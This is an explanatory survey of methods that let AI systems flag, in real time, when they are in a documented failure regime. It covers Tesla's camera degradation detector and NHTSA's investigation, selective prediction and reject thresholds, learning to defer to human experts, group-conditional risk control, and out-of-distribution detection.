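# Training AI systems to recognize in real time when they are inside a known failure regime

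## What a known failure regime is and what it takes to flag one in time

AI systems fail more often in some conditions than in others. A driver-assistance system may work well on a clear day and badly in fog, and a chatbot that handles plain prose may misread idioms. Developers often discover these weaknesses, through testing or accidents, long before they can fix them. One response is to give the system a way to recognize when it has run into a known weakness, so that a person or a stronger system can take over. Engineers have tried this with medical image readers, cars, chatbots and software agents, with mixed results.

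For example, Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), perceives the road through cameras alone, and glare, fog and dust can blind a camera. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it also installed a "degradation detection system" meant to detect when the cameras' view had worsened and alert the driver. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has since identified nine crashes in such conditions, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the detector missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave an alert only immediately before the crash. Tesla started work on an improved detector the day after it reported the fatal crash, and by the company's own analysis the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded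 its investigation, which now covers about 3.2 million cars.

A *failure regime* is a describable class of inputs or situations in which a system fails much more often than usual. Low sun in the camera is one. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) gives a formal version for what it calls an error slice, a subset of the inputs on which the model's average loss (a numerical measure of error) exceeds the overall average by a set margin ε:

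E[loss | input in the slice] > E[loss] + ε

The paper adds that the slice should be as coherent as possible, so that a person can interpret it. Without this condition, "everything the model gets wrong" would count as a slice, which would not help anyone predict the next error. A failure regime becomes known once the developers have recorded it from tests, incidents or error logs.

A chest X-ray study shows how a failure regime becomes known. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort inputs into categories, one of which was collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the classifier's mistakes and found that a great many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, and 80%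 of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one, so the classifier had apparently learned to use the drain as a sign of a collapsed lung.

The team measured the damage with the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The overall AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung was a respectable 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with drains and only 0.77 for patients without. Performance on patients without drains matters more because an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

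Such a record applies to only one model. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, ran the same comparison on a newer model and found a much smaller gap, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Some of the drain labels were wrong, so the true gap is uncertain, and the model was still overconfident. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue more generally that the set of inputs a model handles correctly, which they call its scope, is likely to change whenever the network's design or weights change. An update can therefore make a list of known weaknesses out of date.

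### Unsure, unfamiliar, or on the record

Three signals get confused in discussions of this subject. A system may be unsure of its answer, its input may be unlike anything in the training data, or its input may match a weakness the developers have documented. Each can occur without the other two.

Uncertainty is different from both unfamiliarity and a known weakness. A typical classifier gives each category a number between 0 and 1, and the largest is its *confidence score*. The developer picks a *threshold* and treats any answer that scores below it as doubtful. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines photographs from ImageNet, a standard training collection, that contain several objects. Confidence is low on these photographs because more than one label would be right. They are still familiar, since they come from the same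 collection as the training data, and developers may not have recorded them as a weakness.

An *out-of-distribution input* comes from a different source or population than the training data. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane shares the features that the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with high confidence. Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless, and flagging one that the system would have handled correctly is a *false alarm*. When Guérin and colleagues moderately brightened a set of test images, accuracy fell from about 94% to 80%, so if a detector had flagged every brightened image, about four out of five flags would have been false alarms.

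Idioms and metaphors are a documented weakness of *language models*, programs that generate text by predicting one *token* (a word or a piece of one) after another. "Spill the beans" may describe a betrayed secret or a mess on the kitchen floor, and only the context shows which. Because the words are common and the model may answer with full confidence, checks for unfamiliar input or low confidence may not reveal the problem. A developer who has recorded the weakness can still look for inputs that match it.

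Confident errors on familiar-looking inputs are the hard case, and recent measurements suggest they are frequent. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of language models' wrong answers contained no hedge such as "probably" or "I think". Hedging had an AUROC of 0.56 as a warning signal, where AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a random failure above a random success. Some of the study's questions left out what they referred to. This failure regime is easy to describe, but the models got 52% of the answers they attempted wrong, and only 27 of 471 attempts named an assumption or mentioned the missing context first.

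Asking a model how sure it is may not help either. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examines an Apple model that runs on the user's device and states an average confidence of about 99%. Its stated confidence scores only 0.529 on one task and 0.519 on another at separating right answers from wrong ones. Asking this model the same question five times and checking whether the answers agreed did work.

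That remedy has a limit, because the model repeats some errors across samples. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tests questions in which a word has a special local meaning that the model has not received, such as a contract term defined on a missing page. For everyday words with a new meaning, disagreement across ten samples scored only 0.557 at flagging errors, where 0.5 is chance, and stated confidence scored 0.463. The model reads the word in its ordinary sense on each attempt. The same signals did somewhat better on invented words and on words that kept their usual meaning, scoring between 0.60 and 0.72. For everyday words with a new meaning, the description of the regime ("a common word, used in a special sense, with no definition supplied") provides information that the model's confidence mostly lacks.

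### From the record to the rescue

When a system itself signals, during operation, that it is in a failure regime, the term here is *self-flagging*. The transfer of a decision or of control that follows is a *handback*, and whoever takes over, whether a person, a team or a stronger system, is the *receiver*. For all this to prevent harm, a chain of four links has to hold:

1. The developers have recorded the weakness.
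2. The system recognizes it when it comes up in use.
3. The warning comes before the harm, with enough time left to act (in cars, engineers call this interval the time budget).
4. The receiver copes.

Some invented numbers show how the links combine. Suppose a weakness is on the record, and the system recognizes it in 80% of the cases where it would cause a failure. Half of those warnings come early enough, and the receiver copes with 90% of the early ones. The share of failures averted is then

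0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36,

a little over a third, although two of the three numbers look good. A perfect recognizer would raise the result only to 0.45, and a perfect receiver only to 0.40. Lifting the share of timely warnings from 0.5 to 0.9 would bring it to 0.65. The first link enters as one more factor. If only 70% of all failures fall into recorded regimes, the original 0.36 shrinks to about 0.25 of the total, assuming that nothing catches the rest.

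Each factor has to apply to the cases that passed the previous link, which may not be average. Fog that hides a stopped truck from a camera may also hide it from the driver, so a driver who handles 90% of warnings in general could do much worse on warnings given in fog.

NHTSA's questions to Tesla follow nearly the same order. In its July 2 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks which visibility conditions FSD recognizes and which it cannot. It then asks how long FSD takes to recognize an obstruction after it comes into view, to issue an alert after detection, and to disengage after the alert. As for the receiver, NHTSA notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they had to step in. Even the first link looks unreliable, because Tesla described limits in its data and labeling that prevented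 it from identifying the relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

The multiplication leaves out false alarms, and without them the second link is trivial, since a system that flags everything recognizes every failure. Suppose that a model fails on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and that a detector flags 80% of the failures and 5% of the successes. That makes 80 useful flags and 495 false alarms, so only about one flag in seven marks a real failure. A stricter threshold removes false alarms but also misses some of the 80 failures. The AUROC is not enough to choose the threshold, because it summarizes the ranking over all thresholds, while a working system has to run at one. False alarms waste the receiver's time, and they can also weaken the fourth link. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that users who see too many requests for approval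 sometimes tune them out.

### Where recognition can sit

The simplest way to recognize a known failure regime is with a written boundary rule. Such rules suit *agents*, which are language models that choose their own steps and use tools such as e-mail or accounting software to complete a task. Anthropic calls the instructions and guardrails around such a model its harness, and gives the example of a harness that has the model flag any expense above $100. Anyone can read and test such a rule. If ordinary program code enforces it, the rule holds however confident the model is, whereas an instruction works only if the model follows it. The drawback is that someone must state the boundary in terms a machine can check, which is easy for a dollar amount but hard for a word used in an unusual sense.

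A *separate monitor* is a second program that watches the model. Guérin and colleagues define a perfect monitor as one that outputs 0 when the model's answer is correct and 1 when it is wrong. Real monitors approximate this. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, built one for figurative language. It uses the probabilities that the language model assigns to the tokens of the input sentence. One of its measures is surprisal, −log₂ P(token | preceding tokens), which is high when a token is unexpected. A small classifier learns from past right and wrong answers which patterns of surprisal and related measures precede an error, and it estimates the chance of failure before the model has produced a word. In the paper's worked example, the classifier estimated an 81% chance of failure, and the model did fail.

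A monitor built from a record of past failures tends to miss kinds of failure that aren't in the record. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that re-checks a working agent system's output every day for each failure pattern on file. Such failures had previously gone unnoticed for anywhere from 13 hours to 60 days, so a check within 24 hours is an improvement, though still too late to prevent immediate harm. The monitor caught none of the four incidents that its developers had held back to test it. Four is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with the design, which automates the search for known patterns and leaves people to find new ones.

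A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be correct, using activations from after the model had processed the question and before it generated the first token. Probes trained on trivia also worked on other sets of factual questions, and they predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did. So the activations can contain usable information about a coming error that never appears in the text. This signal is harder to read when the model reasons at length before it answers. In one such setting in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe reached an AUROC of only 0.64, while a more flexible one reached 0.76.

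Finally, developers can train the model itself to recognize a failure regime, mainly through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. *Fine-tuning* continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples, here examples of flagging at the right moment. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces many outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The trained model can respond by expressing doubt, pausing, or passing a question to a stronger model. Anthropic says that it places Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing over assuming. It reports that Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. This is the right direction, but the rate of check-ins does not show how many came where Claude would otherwise have gone wrong.

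Trained flagging also has a weakness, because the network that makes the mistake must also produce the warning. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a model that learned to insert an "uncertain" marker into its reasoning. Before training, instructing the model to use the marker was not enough. When asked who released the 2012 record *Red*, it named Taylor Swift instead of her record label and did not insert the marker. After training, it still left some errors unmarked. When asked which sport has positions called driver, bucket, hole and point, it gave a wrong answer in a single step, with no reasoning in which a marker could have appeared.

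## Classifiers that decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong

An image classifier does nothing until it gives an answer, so a refusal always comes before any harm. This makes classifiers the easiest systems for studying handback, since they mostly avoid the timing problem that Tesla's detector had. The remaining problem is deciding which inputs to refuse. Engineers use the term *selective prediction* for prediction by a system that may decline some inputs and pass them to someone else.

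### Chow's rule and the risk-coverage curve

The idea dates from 1957, when C. K. Chow studied machines that recognize characters. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then described an optimal rule for declining and the trade-off between errors and refusals that follows from it. The rule rests on a simple cost model, which *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* summarizes. A correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1, and a refusal costs d. If the most likely class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average and declining costs d. The classifier should therefore answer only when

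1 − p ≤ d, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − d.

Suppose that misreading an X-ray counts as a loss of 1 and having a radiologist check the image counts as a loss of d = 0.1. The classifier should then answer when its top class has a probability of at least 0.9. At 0.93, answering has an expected loss of 0.07, which is less than the 0.1 for declining. At 0.80, the expected loss is 0.20, so the radiologist should check the image. If a check counted as a loss of 0.5, a two-class classifier would never need to decline, because its top class always has a probability of at least 0.5.

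*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class instead. Overconfidence is the dangerous kind of error because it makes a classifier answer when it should decline. The Apple model described earlier, whose stated confidence averages about 99%, would hardly ever decline under the rule unless d were tiny.

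Developers can avoid some of this trouble by choosing the threshold from data. They then need a score that ranks the answers well, even if its values aren't accurate probabilities. They can describe the result by its *coverage*, the share of inputs that the system answers, and its *selective risk*, the error rate on those answers.

Suppose a classifier labels ten X-rays and, when its answers are ranked from most to least confident, the fifth, eighth and tenth are wrong. If it gives only the top four answers, coverage is 40% and selective risk, the error rate among the answers given, is zero. Including the fifth answer raises the risk to 1/5, or 20%. The next two answers are correct, so the risk falls to 1/7, about 14%. The eighth raises it to 25%. Plotting risk against coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*, which in this example stays at zero up to 40% coverage, then follows a sawtooth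 up to the classifier's ordinary error rate of 30% at full coverage.

The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this area to compare methods for rejecting bad image captions. For the ten X-rays, it is the average of the ten risks, about 0.13. A perfect ranking, with all three errors at the bottom, would give 0.06, and a random one would average 0.30. If the error in fifth place moved to the top, so that the classifier's most confident answer was wrong, the area would rise to 0.34. That is worse than random, although the classifier makes the same three mistakes. The area rises so much because the most confident answer is included at every level of coverage.

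### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A threshold that looks good on past data may have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose one that keeps the error rate below a chosen target with high probability. Their method takes a finished network and a set of labeled images that played no part in its training. It sorts the images by the network's top score and then searches for the lowest threshold that passes a statistical test:

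1. Pick a candidate threshold, and count the n images that score above it and the k errors among them.
2. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the rate b at which k or fewer errors in n answers would occur with only a small probability δ.
3. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold, which answers more images. If it is above, try a higher one.

In symbols, b solves

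Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. Each candidate is another chance to pass by luck, so the method divides δ by the number of steps in the search. With 25,000 images and an overall δ of 0.001, the search takes 15 steps. To certify an error rate below 2%, a threshold would then need at least 476 answered images even if none of the answers were wrong.

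The best-known result comes from ImageNet, the photograph collection mentioned earlier. Geifman and El-Yaniv set a target error rate of at most 2%, guaranteed with 99.9% probability. They counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. On new test images, ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, answered 59% and erred on 1.9% of those. When only the single best guess counted, coverage fell to 26% for the same target, so someone else would have had to label the other three quarters of the photographs. The guarantee held in both cases.

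Others have since applied the method to language models. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, fix a list of candidate thresholds in advance and keep the most permissive one that passes. If none passes, their procedure returns no threshold, so the developer learns before release that the model cannot meet the target with that score.

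### Training the refusal, and counting the receiver's mistakes

Adding a refusal threshold after training does not change the network, which was trained to do well on every input, including those it will later refuse. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trained the classifier and the refusal together. They compare this to a student who may choose five of ten exam questions and prepares only the five easiest topics, while a network with a threshold added later is like a student who has to study all ten.

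One such classifier has one output that predicts the label and another, the selection head, that decides whether to answer. During training, each error is weighted by the selection head's score for answering, and a penalty applies if coverage, the share of images the network answers, falls below a set target. With only these two outputs, the network would settle on a convenient subset of the images before it had learned useful features. To prevent this, the developers add a third output that must classify every training image, and they discard it after training.

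On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the plain network misclassified 6.79% of images when it answered on all of them (full coverage). At 80% coverage, a confidence threshold cut the error to 1.05%, and SelectiveNet cut it to 0.86%. At 70% coverage, the figures were 0.42% and 0.32%. SelectiveNet's relative improvement over the threshold is real, but the threshold alone achieved most of the reduction in error. On a collection of house-number images, SelectiveNet had no advantage at 95% coverage.

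All of these methods either ignore what happens after a refusal or assign it a fixed penalty. In practice, another decision-maker still has to decide, and that person makes mistakes too. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced *learning to defer*, in which training counts the errors of the whole system. For each input, the loss is the model's if it answers and the decision-maker's if it defers. Refusing at a fixed penalty is the special case in which the decision-maker does equally well on every input.

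Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for melanoma but is poor at spotting the kind without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing such tumors, the cautious policy of handing every suspected case to the doctor makes the outcome worse, and the model should answer despite its low confidence.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put this into a rule. If the receiver's time costs nothing extra, the system should hand over when

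P(top class is right | input) ≤ P(receiver is right | input).

Chow's rule sent the X-ray with p = 0.80 to the radiologist. If she reads such images correctly only 60% of the time, sending it to her doubles the expected error rate from 20% to 40%. If she is right 99% of the time, even the image with p = 0.93 should go to her. The decision can also include a penalty for the time she spends.

Mozannar and Sontag train such a system by adding a "defer" output to an ordinary classifier, alongside its labels. The loss rewards the correct label on every example, and also rewards "defer" when the expert's recorded decision was right. Learning to classify and defer together lets the classifier specialize. In one constructed example, an expert handles the larger of two groups perfectly. A simple classifier fitted to both groups can't separate the classes in either, but one that leaves the larger group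 to the expert can concentrate on the smaller. Mozannar and Sontag cite content moderation at Facebook and other platforms as a practical case of this division of work, where software filters out obvious violations and human moderators screen the rest. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers choosing among several experts whose costs vary with the input.

Madras and colleagues also tested deferral to a receiver with a known weakness. In one task, the model predicted whether a defendant would reoffend and could defer to the receiver, a second program with extra information. The team made the receiver unreliable on younger defendants by reversing 30% of its decisions about them. The model that learned to defer sent the receiver more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. At every rate of deferral, the combined system was more accurate than one trained with a fixed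 penalty for declining. The best combinations also outperformed both the receiver and an ordinary classifier working alone.

A threshold on the model's score could not have achieved this, because the score does not indicate whether a defendant is young or old. The system needs the input itself to decide when to defer. The same should hold for a documented failure regime, where the developers know something about the input that the score may not reflect.

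The receiver in this experiment was simulated, though, because real decision data were hard to obtain. Unlike the simulated receiver, a radiologist who sees only hard images all day might make different kinds of mistakes on the thousandth case than on the first. Learning to defer also still requires records of the receiver's decisions, ideally on the inputs in question, and a hospital may have very few of these for a rare failure regime.

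### What happens on a known weakness

The guaranteed thresholds limit a classifier's average error over all the inputs it answers, provided that future inputs resemble the calibration data, the labeled examples used to choose the threshold. Inputs in a known failure regime may not resemble that data. Even if they do, the error rate on them can be high while the average stays within the limit.

Imagine a camera system that errs on 1% of the images it answers in clear weather and on 20% of those it answers in fog. If fog makes up 5% of the answered images, the overall error rate is

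0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%,

so the system meets a 2% target while it fails on every fifth foggy image. In a foggier month, with a share of 20%, the overall error rises to 4.8%. Neither the model nor the fog has changed, only the amount of it.

Changing the wording of a prompt can have a similar effect on a language model. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold meant to keep errors among a small model's answers below 10%. When they changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate under the old threshold was 20.3%. Recalibrating lowered it to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%.

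Averaging over groups is the more serious problem, because it can remain even when the data stay the same. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested confidence thresholds on five image and text datasets where earlier work had found that models relied on a misleading cue. One task was to find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays, where a chest tube can mislead a model as the drains did in the collapsed-lung study.

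As the models declined more often, average accuracy rose on all five collections. Accuracy on the worst-served group did not reliably follow:

- In photographs of celebrities, where the task was to identify hair color, it fell. Within the worst group, the more confident the model was, the more likely it was to be wrong.
- On the chest X-rays, on photographs of birds and on a set of online comments, it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.
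- On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as coverage dropped to half. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95% over the same range, so the gap widened from 12 points to 20.

Jones and colleagues also compared each system with a hypothetical one that gives the same number of right and wrong answers but spreads them across the groups at random. The real systems did substantially worse on the worst-performing group than the hypothetical ones.

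Declining to answer when confidence is low can reduce accuracy in groups where the model makes many confident errors. An answer's *margin* is the model's confidence, made negative if the answer is wrong. A confidence threshold removes answers with margins near zero, whether they are right or wrong. In most groups, these answers include a large share of the errors, so removing them helps. In a group where the model follows a misleading cue, many errors have large negative margins and many correct answers have margins near zero, so the threshold removes many correct answers and keeps many errors.

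Suppose that the margins of a large group follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and those of a small group follow one with a mean of −0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Without refusals, the model is right on 84% of the large group and 31% of the small one. If it declines every input with a confidence below 1, accuracy rises to 96% in the large group and falls to 18% in the small one. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions that includes the bell curve, declining more inputs raises accuracy if it starts at 50% or more and lowers it if it starts below 50%. Accuracy for the worst group in the celebrity photographs started below 50%.

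Jones and colleagues' remedy is to improve the classifier first, using a training method called group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which minimizes the loss on whichever group currently does worst. When these models declined more often, accuracy in the worst group improved on every dataset, at roughly the same rate as in the hypothetical even-handed system. The method needs group labels during training, which Jones and colleagues count as a drawback because such labels are often missing. A developer with a recorded failure regime is in a better position than most, because they can use the record to choose which inputs to label.

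### A separate threshold for each group

The other response is to keep the model and change the thresholds. Salem and colleagues start from *conformal risk control*, their term for using calibration data to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate within a limit with a set probability. *Group-conditional* risk control applies the same requirement to each group separately. In their version, the system first checks a question against the threshold for its group. If the question fails, the system tries a more general threshold, calibrated only on the questions the group thresholds left unanswered. Testing several groups increases the chance that one passes by luck, so each test has to be stricter.

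The team tried this on 1,172 school science questions, sorted into easy, medium and hard, with an error budget of 10%. They repeated the experiment 500 times with different random splits of the data:

| Model | Answered, one threshold | Answered, group thresholds | Trials over budget, one threshold | Trials over budget, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
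| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

The single threshold should have gone over budget in at most 5% of trials. Salem and colleagues blame the excess on their small calibration sets, of about 586 questions. Their choice of threshold may also have contributed, because they keep the most permissive of 100 candidates without making the test stricter to account for the repeated tries, as Dong and Shinnou do.

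Separate thresholds mattered more when the mix of questions changed. The team calibrated on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a set in which half were hard. A single threshold went over budget in 47% of trials for Qwen and 32% for Llama. A simple version with one threshold per difficulty group never went over budget for either model, but it did in 11% of trials for Gemma.

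To separate the effect of the groups from the effect of answering fewer questions, Salem and colleagues gave the single threshold the same coverage as the group method. In five of six comparisons, the two did about equally well on the worst-served difficulty group. At its usual, higher coverage, the single threshold had let that group exceed the budget in 70% to 96% of trials. So most of the protection came from answering fewer questions. The group method's contribution was to find a safe level of coverage automatically, which a developer with a single threshold would not have known how to set.

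The method also needs data from each group. Even with no errors, certifying an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence takes 29 answered examples, and certifying one below 1% takes 299. A handful of recorded incidents is too few for either limit. If a model is too weak, there is nothing to certify. On a harder test, two of the three models erred on more than 56% of questions and ended up declining everything. That may be the right outcome for a recorded failure regime, but a fixed rule ("always hand over inputs of this kind") would achieve it more simply. Either approach would leave one group of users waiting for a human much more often than the rest.

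Group thresholds also require the system to know which group an input belongs to while it is running, which group DRO does not. Salem and colleagues sorted their questions by the model's own confidence, so a confident error would land among the easy questions, under the wrong threshold. When they sorted by a different model's confidence instead, the separate thresholds still went over budget less often after the shift, in 2% to 7% of trials compared with 31% to 39% for the single threshold. Neither way of sorting uses a developer's record of known weaknesses. With the chest X-rays, a program would first have to detect that the image shows no tube, and it could get that wrong too.

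## Detectors of unfamiliar inputs and predictors trained on past errors

Researchers have put a great deal of work into novelty detectors, which tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, on the theory that a model is likely to fail on what it has never seen. Others train a program on the model's past errors to predict new ones. Novelty detectors are easier to build because they need no record of failures, but for the same reason they can miss a weakness that the developers already know about.

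### Scores for unfamiliarity

In 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a simple baseline for finding out-of-distribution inputs, which researchers still use for comparison. The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score, called a *logit*, for each class. The *softmax* function turns the logits z into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The largest of these numbers is the confidence score from the previous sections. The baseline, called *maximum softmax probability*, flags an input as unfamiliar when this score falls below a threshold.

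Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks gives an image the logits 6, 2 and 1. The softmax score for "cat" is then 0.98. A second image with the logits 3, −1 and −2 also scores 0.98, because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. The second image's lower logits may mean that it resembles none of the three classes very well, but softmax discards this information.

The *energy score*, which Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps it. In its basic form,

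E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k).

The first image has an energy of −6.0 and the second −3.0. Higher energy means a less familiar image, so a threshold of −4 would flag only the second.

Other detectors use the network's *features*, the activations in the layer just before the logits. A common choice is the *Mahalanobis distance*. The developer computes the average feature vector μ_c for each class c and a matrix Σ that describes how the features spread around these averages. For a new input with features h, the detector computes

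min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

which is the squared distance to the nearest class average, adjusted for the usual spread in each direction. A large value suggests an unfamiliar input.

All three scores work on a finished network that has seen only familiar data. *Outlier exposure* changes the training instead. The developer collects a set of images from outside the classes and trains the network to be unsure about them:

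loss = (ordinary loss on familiar images) + α · (loss on outliers, with equal probability for every class as the target)

Outlier exposure trains the network to give every class the same probability when the input is an outlier, so with ten classes each gets 0.1. The weight α sets how much this objective counts relative to ordinary accuracy. Among these methods, outlier exposure comes closest to training a system on a known failure regime, because the developer chooses examples of what the network should flag.

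### How often the detectors work

Researchers often summarize a detector by its *false-positive rate at 95% detection*, or FPR@95, but they don't all define it the same way. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for such detectors, sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar images, and FPR@95 is the share of familiar images that it flags by mistake. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the familiar images. Their FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar images that it also accepts, which is a miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate of 5%.

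By that measure, detectors based on logits did badly, missing more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average across 14 networks trained on ImageNet. If 1% of images were unfamiliar, as in the earlier example of false alarms, at best one flag in 13 would be correct.

The result depends heavily on how much the unfamiliar images differ from the training images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of small photographs, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects as a near shift and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as a far one. On ImageNet, they found that detectors often have a much higher AUROC on far shifts than on near ones, partly because they sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far by how hard they were for detectors. None of the nearly 40 methods they compared was the best on every dataset. All current approaches did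 worse when the test also included altered versions of familiar images, such as a blurry photograph of a dog, which the detector should accept.

Newer networks still handle near shifts poorly. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) is a test made of out-of-distribution images from ImageNet's validation set, which researchers normally use to check accuracy on familiar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, every network trained on labeled categories also accepted most of the unfamiliar ones. Neither a stronger network nor a better choice among 21 detectors solved the problem. For models trained on images together with text, using a list of words for things outside the known categories improved on the best other detector for six of eight models, by 1.4 to 8.7 points, and the choice of words appeared to be crucial.

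Results can be worse outside image recognition. *MOOD* (2026) tests detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 combinations of settings, every detector that used no labeled examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Small classifiers trained on labeled examples averaged only 0.54.

### When detection is learnable

There are mathematical reasons for this unevenness. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied what a detector can learn if its training data contain no unfamiliar examples. The learner receives n familiar examples, and its detector then faces a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Detection counts as learnable if a single algorithm gets close to the lowest achievable error as n grows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources in a given set:

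average of [error of the learned detector − lowest achievable error] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) shrinks to 0

Researchers have proved that no algorithm can learn to detect inputs from unfamiliar sources if the set of possible sources is unrestricted. When the familiar and unfamiliar sources overlap, some inputs could have come from either. The best decision on those inputs depends on how common they are in the unfamiliar source, and the learner has no data from that source. Some of the impossibility results hold even when the sources do not overlap.

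The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), also gives conditions under which detection is learnable. One case is images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in content and style, which fits the better results on far shifts. Fang, Li and colleagues advise designing different detectors for different situations, because developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

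Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached a somewhat more hopeful conclusion. They relaxed the definition of learnability to let the number of examples needed vary from case to case, with no limit fixed in advance. Even then, the absence of overlap does not guarantee that detection is learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Detection is learnable if a gap wider than some known distance τ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag everything else. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and its rate of false alarms will approach zero as the training examples fill in the familiar region. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on popular benchmarks because those data happen to have properties of this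 sort.

### The wrong question

Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that the usual scores measure the wrong thing. Logits show whether a network's classification is uncertain, and features show whether its representation of an input is unusual, but neither estimates the probability that the input came from a different source.

To show the difference, they trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features did not contain the information needed to do so.

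They found the same problem in text. They gave sentence pairs from a different collection to a model that was 96.3% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detectors missed more than 95% of the new pairs, which is no better than flagging 5% of all inputs at random. However, the new pairs pose the same task, so the model may have judged many of them correctly, and flagging those would only have wasted the receiver's time.

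Li and colleagues then measured how much better a detector could do with examples of the unfamiliar images. They trained a simple classifier, which they call an oracle, on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, and it consistently outperformed the best ordinary detector. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on a near shift was more than 5 points short of perfect. No detector that uses those features can close that gap. In another experiment, limiting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful features raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the best features for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

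The objection also applies to outlier exposure. In a test on CIFAR-10, the method improved detection on most of the collections with new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also taught the network to be unsure over a wide range of inputs, which reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images and offset some of the benefit of better detection.

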